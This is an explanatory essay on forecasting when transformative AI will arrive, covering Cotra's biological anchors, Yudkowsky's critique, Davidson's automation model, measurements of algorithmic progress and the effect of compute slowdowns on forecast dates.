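C is the compute available, K is what people know about building AI, and R is the compute needed to build it with that knowledge. Forecasters can graph C, but nobody can graph K, and almost nothing is known about R. Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict a date without knowing today's minimum.

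### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky argued that brains and chips use computation as differently as they use energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He argued that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about how brains compute than about how they use energy.

He also expected a well-designed machine to need fewer operations than a brain. Most neurons can fire no more than about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do much of its work in parallel, while a chip can perform a billion steps in sequence in the same time. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse often fails. His other argument, that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic limit, is weaker because it concerns the energy used per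 operation and is little evidence of how many operations thinking requires.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who reviewed the dispute in *Biological Anchors* (2022), quotes Karnofsky's reply. Karnofsky would have taken a forecast based on watts seriously if AI had steadily improved with power use, if machines had begun to see and to recognise speech as their power use approached the brain's, and if no better measure existed. Compute comes much closer to meeting these conditions than watts do.

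The scaling laws support part of this reply, since they show that networks improve with compute. But they don't depend on any facts about brains, so they don't show that 10^15 FLOP per second is an important threshold. There is less evidence for the threshold. Cotra judged that AlphaStar, which runs on about as much computation as a honeybee's brain, was about as impressive as a honeybee, but Alexander reasonably asks in *Biological Anchors*, "Impressive at what?" Cotra's report also used Paul Christiano's comparison of evolved and engineered systems. The evolved systems were usually better by a few orders of magnitude, though the estimates spanned five.

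An error of five orders of magnitude would move the date in the earlier worked example by only about nine years. But the ratio changes as engineers learn. Solar panels were several orders of magnitude worse than plants a few decades ago and may eventually beat them.

### The record of earlier forecasts

Yudkowsky described Cotra's report as the latest in a series of forecasts based on biological quantities. Moravec had estimated the computation of one brain. In about 2006, someone on the internet had corrected this to the computation of evolution, about 10^43 operations, and concluded that AI was a long way off. Cotra then replaced evolution with the training of a brain-sized network. Each forecaster corrected the previous one's choice of biological quantity, but Yudkowsky thought the mistake was using one at all. He also repeated a joke attributed to the writer Charles Platt that every forecast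 puts AI thirty years away, as Cotra's 2020 report did with its forecast of 2050.

The joke fits the data only loosely. According to *Biological Anchors*, Matthew Barnett fitted a line to past forecasts and found a poor match. The match improved when he dropped every forecast of a date after 2100, a cut he called super arbitrary. The median of the remaining forecasts was 25 years ahead.

Moravec's failure is also less clear than Yudkowsky's essay presents it. The essay's imaginary Moravec predicts AI by 2010. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec actually expected a $10 million supercomputer to match the brain's computing power by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. He also wrote of human equivalence in forty years, which means 2028. Supercomputers reached his estimate of the brain's computing power in 2008. But his forecasts from the 1970s did fail, and Yudkowsky is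 right that nothing like human intelligence appeared in 2008 when the hardware became available.

Cotra could explain the error in Moravec's date by the compute needed for training, which he had left out. Yudkowsky answered that Moravec could not have known about it, because in 1988 people wrote a chess program and ran it. Methods that use thousands or billions of times more compute for training than for running the result took over later. A forecaster in 2020 might be just as unaware of how the next method would use compute.

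### Running the trend backwards

In 2007 the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged the output of 107 separate models. Nobody knew how to train one huge model instead, because wider neural networks helped little and deeper ones didn't work. Yudkowsky points out that researchers in this tradition already held the view Sutton later called the bitter lesson. They were right to prefer data over handmade rules, but they had no method that kept improving with more compute.

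Cotra's model accounts for better methods by halving the compute required for training every two to three years. Yudkowsky objected that a smooth trend can't represent a change of method. He argued that extending the trend backwards implies that researchers with 2006 techniques and about fifty times the compute could have matched anything achieved in 2021. It also implies that they could have built a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. He found both implications absurd.

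Christiano's chess comparison, in the comments on the essay, helps to show what went wrong. Modern software would have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less compute than the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold. At the playing strength of 2015, however, better software matters more than better hardware, because extra compute basically can't bring the old programs up to that level.

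Cotra's trend came mainly from image networks that needed less and less compute to match AlexNet, so it measured how much newer methods reduce the compute needed to reach an existing standard. To estimate a requirement with 2020 algorithms, a forecaster instead has to know how much compute those algorithms would need to reach a standard that nobody has met. That amount can be far larger, or infinite. Yudkowsky's objection is correct on this point, but it doesn't give the forecaster a number to use.

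### Why many routes suggest an earlier date

An unknown future method could require more compute or less. Yudkowsky expected less on balance, because developers look for the cheapest way to build something and knowledge rarely disappears. By his account, moving from evolutionary search to gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its errors, had already lowered the estimated compute requirement by ten orders of magnitude.

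Suppose the route Cotra describes has a 50% chance of success by 2052, and a route that needs less compute has an independent 30% chance of success by then. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7, or 65%, and adding more routes cannot lower it.

This works only if the 50% is sound, and Yudkowsky didn't think it was. He suspected that a network with GPT's exact architecture would stop improving soon after GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. His imaginary opponent pointed out that if the known route fails, Cotra's date is not an upper limit, and better methods won't necessarily produce AI before then. Yudkowsky granted that there was "some justice" in this. He then made two separate claims, that her method gave very little information about the date and that he had other reasons to think the date was too late. He declined to name a median year, though he admitted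 that his own seemed to fall well before 2050.

His guess about GPT looks too pessimistic, since developers have used transformers to build models far more capable than GPT-4. But they also changed the training a good deal, and nobody has trained the unmodified architecture at the size of Cotra's brain-sized network, so the guess hasn't been properly tested.

*Biological Anchors* makes a simpler point against the early dates: Moravec expected AI too soon, and the new paradigm (basic approach to building AI) that later took over needed more compute than he had imagined. Karnofsky also doubted that another new paradigm was due. Neural networks had produced most breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and he suspected that approaches had changed more often before 2012 because they were achieving less. He thought it a mistake to confidently expect a new paradigm to dominate by 2040.

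### Does the model only restate Moore's law?

In 2022 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist made a narrower objection, which *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* summarises as the claim that Cotra's model rests essentially on the assumption that Moore's law will continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, somebody can eventually afford almost any training run, even one that repeats evolution.

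Nostalgebraist tried different limits on the fall in computing prices. If computers never got cheaper, the model gave a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100. The chance rose to 52% if prices fell by about three orders of magnitude, and to 78% if they fell as far as Cotra expected.

Each order of magnitude therefore adds about six percentage points, roughly as expected from a model that spreads the requirement over such a wide range. The 34% also shows that spending and better algorithms have some effect on their own. But the median date does depend on prices, and in the middle case it falls near the end of the century instead of in 2052.

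In the retrospective, Alexander replies that Moore's law is one background assumption among many, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth first. That comparison seems too generous. Cheaper computing, unlike the absence of meteors, supplies several of the orders of magnitude the forecast requires, and engineers had serious reasons to expect the trend to slow.

Alexander was more impressed by nostalgebraist's passing remark that Cotra had done little research on algorithmic progress. Alexander thought her estimate of that progress turned out to be her largest error. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* raises the related doubt that the model may do little to narrow anyone's uncertainty, because adding uncertainty about the growth rates would make the range of dates much wider.

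### Bounds instead of a date

Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific weaknesses critics had raised. He wrote that the method acts as if one brute-force training run will produce transformative AI, which it almost certainly won't, and as if compute were the only major obstacle, which it probably isn't. He expected narrow systems to become gradually broader as they attracted money, data and better designs. He used the model only to judge which probabilities were reasonable:

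| Transformative AI by | His own probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two-thirds | one-third to 90% |

By 2060, according to the model, developers will be able to afford training runs as large as almost anyone thinks necessary. They will also have had forty years to find training data and improve their algorithms. Karnofsky said he would be mildly surprised if that weren't enough.

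A bound of this kind still holds only if some approach close to the known ones eventually works, which Yudkowsky doubted. Forty years of research is a reason for confidence that does not depend on FLOP.

The early limit has held up less well. Karnofsky had trouble seeing how anyone could give transformative AI more than a 50% chance of arriving by 2036, partly because tasks with long horizons seemed to need more compute than anyone would have by then. By February 2026, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the dates under discussion ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s. A missing insight would delay AI, so it can't explain why the early limit was too late. If compute becomes available faster than expected, or methods use it better, the early limit fails first.

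### Does compute produce the insights?

In the top-voted comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that hardware deserved "pride of place" in a forecast. *Biological Anchors* reproduces his argument that the compute used in AI has grown by many orders of magnitude, and the human labour by only a few. In his view, more compute improves a system directly, lets researchers run more experiments, and makes methods suited to large computers more attractive. Alexander summarised this as "once the compute is ready, the paradigm will appear".

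If Shulman is right, K in the formula above depends partly on C, and the insight Yudkowsky was waiting for arrives roughly when hardware progress allows it. Moravec had said something similar in 1976. But slow growth in labour doesn't mean slow growth in knowledge. A constant number of researchers still adds to a field's knowledge every year, so the comparison can't show by itself that hardware caused most of the progress.

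Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, asked whether more compute could make the search method of old chess programs as strong as AlphaGo, or make an Eliza-style chatbot, which answers from handwritten patterns, as good as GPT-3. Mark Xu replied that every algorithm benefits from extra compute within a certain range and gains little beyond it. In Xu's view, old and new algorithms perform about equally well with little compute, and a new algorithm mainly extends the range. Xu therefore credited most of the later improvement to the extra compute that the new algorithm made usable.

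The Netflix Prize fits this account well, since its contestants had reached the limits of their methods. However, Kosoy found it suspicious that very different algorithms would all lie on one smooth curve, even if researchers quickly find a good algorithm for each level of compute.

Xu's account also supports some of Cotra's anchors better than others. If researchers always find nearly the best algorithm for the compute they have, they should match the brain by the time they have as much compute as biology used, so that amount is a reasonable upper limit. But Cotra puts 65% of the weight on brain-sized networks trained with 2020 methods. On Xu's account, those methods might stop improving long before they reached that size, and their successors could need quite different amounts of compute.

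### Twelve more orders of magnitude

In March 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, had proposed a way to avoid the brain comparison. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, which Karnofsky refers readers to, he asked what people could have built in 2020 if they had suddenly had a trillion times more compute. A project the size of GPT-3 would then have had about 3 × 10^35 FLOP.

He then described projects that might use it. One, OmegaStar, was a vastly larger version of AlphaStar. Another, Skunkworks, used detailed physical simulations to search for better engineering designs. Anyone who thinks twelve orders of magnitude more compute would not be enough has to explain why none of these projects would succeed.

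Cotra gave roughly even odds that such an amount would suffice. Someone who is 80% confident instead, and spreads that probability evenly over the twelve orders of magnitude, would reach 50% at 7.5 orders. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, that takes 13 or 14 years, so their median date is about 2034. Thinking about the twelve orders can therefore change the date a good deal, even for someone who rejects every biological anchor.

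The exercise avoids the 20-watt objection and makes people discuss particular machines. It still relies on intuition about what an unbuilt machine could do, and people can't list obstacles that nobody has noticed.

### Who was right? The 2026 dispute

In his February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander concluded that the kind of shift Yudkowsky expected had not happened. The scaling laws had mostly held, and better methods had multiplied the effect of compute. He saw two changes in the trends. The first, around 2010, was in the size of training runs, and Cotra already knew about it. The second came around 2024 with test-time compute, in which a trained model does much more computation on each question, for example by writing out long chains of reasoning before it answers. He thought this second change was too small to count as a new paradigm.

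Alexander still gave Yudkowsky credit for arguing that AI would come before the 2050s, either because deep learning paid off quickly or because people invented something else in the meantime. Alexander thought the first was happening, so he considered the reasoning about right.

A LessWrong user argued in a reply that test-time compute was just the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind. The user estimated that GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier numbered model had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before, and concluded that progress had come partly from a source that Cotra's model didn't track. One commenter disagreed, saying that test-time compute had brought perhaps two years of progress almost free but soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't keep replacing larger training runs.

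The reply also criticised the averaging of anchors. If an estimate multiplies five factors and each is wrong by about a factor of two in a random direction, the result is typically wrong by a factor of between four and five. The errors partly cancel, but only if each factor is roughly right to begin with. Alexander had defended the anchors by arguing that the highest and lowest offset each other, so the medium-horizon anchor alone gives almost the same date. This shows that the extreme anchors did little harm, but having doubtful values on either side of the medium-horizon anchor doesn't make it more reliable.

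Whether a paradigm shift occurred depends mostly on what counts as one. Developers still train transformers by gradient descent, so the basic approach of 2020 has survived. But Yudkowsky's objection in 2021 did not require a new paradigm. He gave the example of mixture-of-experts models, which divide a network into parts and use only some of them at a time. He considered these well within deep learning, and wrote that even a shift this small would upset Cotra's calculation if it cut costs by more than half every two years. Algorithms have improved much faster than that by Alexander's own figures, so her calculation failed in the way Yudkowsky said it could.

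That doesn't justify his advice to throw the model away. Alexander reports that the same kind of model, with corrected growth rates, gives a date close to current forecasts, which suggests that its structure was better than its numbers. But agreement with other forecasts is a much weaker test than the arrival of transformative AI, which hasn't happened.

### What Sutton's lesson implies about a 2020 price

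Yudkowsky suggested that the first general AI would probably rely on more knowledge and less brute force than the deep learning of 2021. He mostly meant knowledge of how minds and learning work, not the knowledge of domains such as chess or speech that the bitter lesson warns against building in. Sutton's own plan for human-level AI also depended on a learning method that nobody yet had.

Both of them could therefore expect the methods of 2020 to be replaced by something better. If the bitter lesson is a lasting pattern, a more general method may displace transformers as transformers displaced convolutional networks, and the lesson does not imply that the new method's compute requirements will resemble those in Cotra's table. A believer in the lesson in 2007 would have been right about which kind of method would win, but could not have calculated how much compute it would take to train AlexNet's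 successors.

The earlier worked example gave a date of about 2041. If someone finds a method that needs a thousand times less compute, on top of the assumed algorithmic progress, the date moves to about 2035. A millionfold reduction moves it to about 2030, provided the discovery comes by then. If transformers stop improving before they meet the requirement, the calculation gives no latest date.

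## Counting better algorithms as extra compute, 2023 to 2026

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good networks with less compute, and a compute-centric forecast has to allow for this. Most forecasters treat a better method as extra hardware, so a discovery that halves the compute a task requires counts as a doubling of the compute budget. This measures human insight in FLOP, which lets forecasters extrapolate it as they do chip prices.

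### Effective compute

For a training run in year t,

effective compute = C(t) × A(t)

C is the compute the run uses. A is the efficiency of that year's algorithms compared with those of a base year. If the base year's algorithms need 100 units of compute to reach a certain score and that year's need 5, A is 20.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, estimated A for image recognition. They trained networks designed between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet's accuracy, and counted the FLOP each needed. The best design of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. AlexNet's training took a little under 5 × 10^17 FLOP, so a run of that size with 2019 methods was equivalent to about 2 × 10^19 FLOP with 2012 methods.

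Effective compute is physical compute (C) times algorithmic efficiency (A), so if each grows by some factor, effective compute grows by the product of the two. OpenAI had already estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Algorithms became about 25 times as efficient over those years, so Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold.

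The 44-fold figure depends on fairly arbitrary details. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images, and if its makers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. The method also measures only the compute saved in doing what AlexNet could already do. Hernandez and Brown thought new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than these savings.

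Effective compute also counts an improvement the same way whether it came from general methods or from built-in knowledge, the distinction Sutton cared about most. Hernandez and Brown credited the 44-fold gain to changes such as new connections between layers and an automated search for good designs. These are ideas about how networks learn, and none is specific to leopards. But A would have risen by just as much if an engineer had saved the same number of FLOP by hand-coding a leopard detector.

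### Davidson's model

Cotra assumed that hardware and algorithms would improve along fixed trends. In 2023 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published a model in which progress in both depends on how much research people fund and how much of that research AI can do.

Davidson measured AI capability by the share of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, that AI can readily perform. "Readily" means that an organisation could profitably put the AI to work within about a year if it made this a priority. His median estimate was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would require 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, somewhat more than Cotra's median. He guessed that AI able to do 20% of the tasks would require 10,000 times less, or 10^32 FLOP.

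This gap determines how long the change from useful AI to full automation would take. Davidson argues for a small gap partly by comparing people with chimpanzees. A human brain has about three times as many synapses as a chimpanzee's. Under Chinchilla's rule, a network three times larger needs three times the data, and so about ten times the compute. If chimpanzees could do hardly any of the tasks and people can do them all, a tenfold increase in compute might be enough to close the gap.

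His main argument for a large gap is that machines are much better at some tasks than others. Machines may already do over 80% of the cognitive work that people did in 1700, when most people farmed, but the methods behind this are far from able to do all of it. AI might likewise be able to do 20% of today's tasks long before it could do the rest. He chose the figure of 10,000 by weighing several such arguments, and he thought a much smaller or larger gap was quite possible.

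The model then runs in a loop:

1. Companies spend more on chips and research.
2. Hardware and algorithms improve, though each further improvement takes more work than the last.
3. The largest training run reaches a higher level of effective compute, and the resulting AI can do more tasks.
4. Some of those tasks are part of AI research, which speeds up step 2.

A simple formula gives a rough estimate of this feedback's strength. If AI does a share s of the research tasks at negligible cost and people spread their time over the rest, research goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast. The speedup is 1.25 times at 20%, 1.7 times at 40%, and 10 times at 90%. Davidson's estimates were slightly higher, at 1.3 for 20% and 1.8 for 40%. The effect is therefore modest until AI can do most of the research.

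In his simulations, automation shortened the time from 20% to 100% by a factor of about 2.5. If effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, a 10,000-fold increase would take about seven years. Dividing that by 2.5 gives about three years, which is the median in the model Open Philanthropy published. The match is partly a coincidence, because his simulation also lets spending rise as AI gets closer to 100%, which this calculation leaves out.

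If this loop works, people will supply the insights only until compute can. That would go further than Sutton's 2019 advice to leave discoveries to the system, because the system would also discover better ways to learn. But under the formula, the last few tasks left to people limit the speedup. If AI could do 90% of research but people still had to choose which ideas to pursue, research could go at most ten times as fast. The model also weights tasks only by their economic value, with no other distinction between inventing the transformer and fixing a bug.

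### Where better algorithms come from

Writing effective compute as the product of algorithmic efficiency and physical compute suggests that algorithms would keep improving if physical compute stopped growing. Whether that is true depends on where better algorithms come from.

In 2013 Hanson, who had criticised Moravec's forecast fifteen years earlier, noted the coincidence that hardware and algorithms had improved at similar rates, well within a factor of two, although very different people produce them. Huge companies with coordinated research make the hardware, while most algorithms come from small groups that watch and copy each other. In one production-planning problem, for example, computers found solutions 43 million times faster after 15 years. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 (3 orders of magnitude) and better algorithms for about 43,000 (4.6 orders of magnitude).

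Hanson's preferred explanation was that people always have plenty of decent ideas but can't explore most of them until computers are fast enough. By 2013, individual processors had nearly stopped getting faster, but manufacturers were still putting more of them to work in parallel. Hanson therefore predicted that algorithms able to use many processors at once would have kept improving, while those that have to work step by step would have slowed down.

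Neural networks suit parallel hardware and improved very quickly after 2013. This fits the prediction, but it's weak evidence because neural networks also attracted much more money and many more researchers. Stronger evidence would also include a slowdown in progress on step-by-step algorithms that people cared about just as much.

Epoch AI cited Hanson's argument when it set out three possible sources of better algorithms. They have different consequences for a forecast and for the bitter lesson:

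| Source of better algorithms | If compute stopped growing | Consequence for the bitter lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical insights that people can use at once | Progress would continue | Human understanding is a separate cause of progress |
| Ideas that work only at large scale | Progress would slow after researchers had used the ideas that suit existing machines | Cheaper computing decides which methods win, as Sutton claimed |
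| Experiments that take a lot of compute | Progress would slow, because researchers could test fewer new ideas | Compute matters for finding methods as well as for running them |

Even if theoretical insight were the main source of better algorithms, Sutton's practical advice could still hold, because he wanted researchers to look for insights about learning in general. But his causal claim about the falling cost of computation would be weaker. Forecasters would also need a way to predict insights, which they can't do from chip prices.

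If experiments are the main source of algorithmic progress, a company could speed up that progress without training a larger model, because researchers try out ideas on many smaller runs. The size of the largest training run is then the wrong thing to track. Epoch AI found from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training of its models or to answering users.

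Measurements of A also mix general progress with narrower kinds. Epoch AI pointed out that researchers can do better on ImageNet by inventing methods that learn more efficiently on any task, or by using tricks that help only with ImageNet. A forecast of transformative AI needs the general part, which a measurement on a single task will tend to overstate.

### Gains that grow with scale

The best evidence on this question comes from a study of language models, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Ho and colleagues had estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or nearly threefold each year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced this gain.

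The researchers first trained small transformers and changed one component at a time, such as the method for adjusting weights or the way the network keeps track of word order. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Multiplied together, the separate gains would mean that a modern transformer needs 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, the standard kind of network for text before 2017. The actual saving was only 7.9-fold, because the improvements overlap. Adding published estimates for changes they hadn't tested brought the total saving to about 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

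They then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly easy standard, and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

For example, suppose the error above the floor falls in proportion to C^(−0.08) for an old method and C^(−0.10) for a new one. The factor by which switching reduces the compute needed then grows in proportion to C^0.2. After a millionfold increase in compute, that factor is 16 times as large, even though the new method hasn't changed.

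Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable training run in 2023:

| Change | Compute saved at 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The total is within a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000-fold gain they wanted to explain. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes whose benefits grow with compute account for 88% of it. In a run of only 10^16 FLOP, by contrast, all the algorithmic progress of the period might save a factor of 20, which is less than ten years of Moore's law would save.

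Much of what forecasters had counted as better algorithms may therefore have been a second effect of larger compute budgets. Gundlach and colleagues show how the usual figure can mislead, using a hypothetical series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but it stays twice as efficient as ordinary transformers throughout. A forecaster who used LSTMs as the baseline would report rapid algorithmic progress even though the algorithm had not changed.

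Sutton's argument needs general methods to gain more from each increase in compute than their rivals do. Researchers have measured such a difference between transformers and LSTMs. An LSTM reads one token at a time and must compress everything it has read into a running summary. A transformer has less built in because it learns which earlier tokens to use. But an LSTM is also a general learning method and contains no rules of grammar. The result therefore supports the view that less built-in structure is an advantage at scale, but it doesn't compare learned systems with handmade ones.

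It also offers some support for the view that progress depends on new insights, because one invention, the transformer, supplied 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Growing budgets explain why the transformer became so valuable, but not why somebody thought of it in 2017. A smooth curve for A could reflect a single idea whose benefits took six years to arrive, in which case researchers would need another idea of that size to keep the curve going.

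However, the extrapolation is very long. The networks in the experiments had between 1.6 and 29 million weights, and the fitted curves start at 10^16 FLOP, six orders of magnitude below the point of interest. In the made-up example, changing the new method's exponent from 0.10 to 0.095 lowers the final growth in savings from 16-fold to 9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues also found little research on how best to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. They did not test the choice of training data, which may account for some of what remains unexplained.

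Their result fits both explanations in which hardware drives algorithmic progress. The transformer's advantage was small at first and grew with scale. An idea that looks mediocre on a small network may be excellent on a large one, so researchers also need large experiments to recognise it.

### The growth rate that Cotra missed

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown. She lengthened their 16-month halving time to between two and three years because researchers can aim directly at a score on ImageNet but have no such target for transformative AI. In the passage that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes, she added that a transformative model might need progress on several problems at once, such as vision and language.

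In early 2025, John Crox compared the growth rates in Cotra's and Davidson's models with Epoch AI's measurements. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the models had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, while the measured rate was 10.7-fold. Actual compute grew 3.6-fold a year, and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient each year. The models had assumed that algorithms would become only 1.3 times as efficient each year, which implies compute growth of about 2.8-fold. On a logarithmic scale, underestimating algorithmic progress accounted for roughly three-quarters of the shortfall.

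Cotra's adjustment accounts for only part of her error. Even without it, a 44-fold gain over seven years is 1.7-fold a year, far below 3.0. In the retrospective, Alexander explains that matching AlexNet had become an easy task and researchers had already found most of the savings on it, while they were still finding large ones at the frontier. The experiments with LSTMs and transformers suggest a related explanation, that measuring at AlexNet's modest scale misses gains that appear only in much larger runs.

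The earlier worked example, which assumed a requirement of 10^35 FLOP and growth of 3.6-fold a year, gave a date of about 2041. With the measured rate, the wait is

log(3.3 × 10^11) / log(10.7) ≈ 11.2 years

which counts from 2020 and so gives a date of about 2031. Correcting only the algorithms raises the example's growth rate to 2 × 1.3 × 3.0, or 7.8-fold, and gives 2033. Most of the ten-year change therefore comes from one number.

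To reach 10^35 by 2031, developers would have to pass two suggested limits. The largest run would use about 5 × 10^29 FLOP, and Crox thought that energy supply could start to limit training at around 10^29 FLOP. Algorithms would be some 220,000 times as efficient as in 2020, whereas Cotra had capped the improvement at between 10 and 100,000 times, depending on the anchor.

Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 once it has Epoch AI's numbers. Crox's own account is more complicated, because he made two changes to the model:

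| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original | about 2040 |
| With the measured growth rates | late 2034 |
| With a lower training requirement | 2032 |
| With both changes | late 2028 |

His overall estimate of 2030 is an average over faster and slower scenarios, in most of which growth eventually slows. (In his own text the old and new growth rates are about 2.5-fold and 12-fold, which differ a little from Alexander's figures.)

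Crox based the lower requirement on his judgment that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He estimated the effective compute behind those systems at about 10^27 FLOP. In Davidson's model, AI that can do all the tasks needs about six orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI that can do 1% of them. From these figures, Crox calculated that full automation would take 2 × 10^32 FLOP, 5,000 times less than Davidson had assumed. He admitted that the 2.5% was hard to support with evidence and thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable.

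The measured trends alone bring the date forward by about six years, and a rough judgement about what AI could do in 2024 brings it forward by about eight. Late 2034 is still within the range that people were discussing in 2026. But the close agreement on 2030, which makes it look as if the model had needed only better data, depends heavily on the rough judgement about 2024.

### A better model from less training

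All these forecasts track the largest training run, which became a poorer guide to the best model in 2025. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, the model it replaced, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining alone if compute had kept growing a hundredfold with each numbered GPT.

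Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training it learns to predict text, and in post-training it practises particular kinds of task. Until recently, companies used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make post-training much more productive by having models practise long chains of reasoning. Epoch AI estimates that this let developers get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, post-training costs $2 million either way, but pre-training costs $20 million instead of $200 million.

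OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it chose a smaller one because experiments on large models take more time and compute, and because competitors were catching up or, in coding, already ahead. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing about tenfold every four months. At that rate, it rises from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, and further growth then needs a larger total budget, so Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

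Ranking the two models by training compute would have put them in the wrong order. Effective compute can account for this if A suddenly rose tenfold, but a forecaster can always choose a value of A afterwards that makes C × A match a model's performance. Effective compute is predictive only if A follows a trend measured beforehand, and a tenfold jump from one technique is more than three times the usual yearly gain.

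Once experiments are included, developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, since Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. It is also unclear where a training run begins and ends. If a large model generates training data for a small one, one could reasonably count the compute used to train the large model towards the small model's total.

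All this is consistent with the bitter lesson, since post-training also uses computation to improve performance through learning. But people had to invent the technique, and they still have to design suitable practice tasks, which a larger computer doesn't make faster.

Reasoning models also do more computation for each answer, so a system that is cheaper to train can be more expensive overall. Suppose one system costs $200 million to train and 1 cent per answer, while another costs $20 million to train and 10 cents per answer. The second is cheaper overall until it has given two billion answers. A system that did much of the world's work would pass that number quickly. Moravec had counted only the computation needed to run a mind, and Cotra mostly the computation needed to train one, but a forecast of when AI will transform the economy needs both.

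### If compute growth slows

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) forecast AI time horizons on the assumption that progress in algorithms depends entirely on compute. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as how long a person takes to do software tasks that the model completes with 50% success. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

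Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first equation, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute. The second equation describes how algorithms improve. E is the compute researchers use for experiments, λ measures how much it helps to run more experiments, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate is constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If all uses of compute grow at the same rate and that rate halves, the long-run growth rates of algorithms and the time horizon also halve.

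The model implies that, for a fixed algorithm, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used the same methods at several sizes. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation, or 95% after an adjustment for how well each model balanced size and data. The line flattened slightly at the top, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive. The test concerns only the first equation, so it gives no information about whether algorithms depend on experiments.

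OpenAI projected that its compute growth would slow from about 2028. Under those projections, AI reaches a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. If the AI has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. The dates are probably too late, since time horizons have grown faster since about 2024, but the delays show how much a forecast can depend on the supply of chips.

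The same reasoning applies to the worked example. Suppose effective compute grows at the measured rate until 2028, and then the growth of compute changes:

| Growth in compute after 2028 | Date if algorithms keep improving 3-fold a year | Date if algorithms slow down with compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold a year, as before | 2031 | 2031 |
| 1.9-fold a year, half the old rate on a logarithmic scale | 2032 | 2034 |
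| None | 2035 | Far later |

Whether algorithms are an independent input barely affects the forecast date while compute keeps growing, but almost entirely determines it if that growth stops. Under the second equation, algorithms would still improve with fixed experimental compute, but more and more slowly. With β at 0.6, for example, the remaining 1,800-fold gain would take about 130 years.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments, rather than researchers, limit algorithmic progress. They acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out a software-only version of Davidson's loop, in which AI systems keep improving their own algorithms on existing hardware. Past growth can't show whether the assumption is right, because compute and the number of researchers increased together. A direct test would be to keep a laboratory's experimental compute fixed, add many AI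 researchers, and measure whether its algorithms improved faster.

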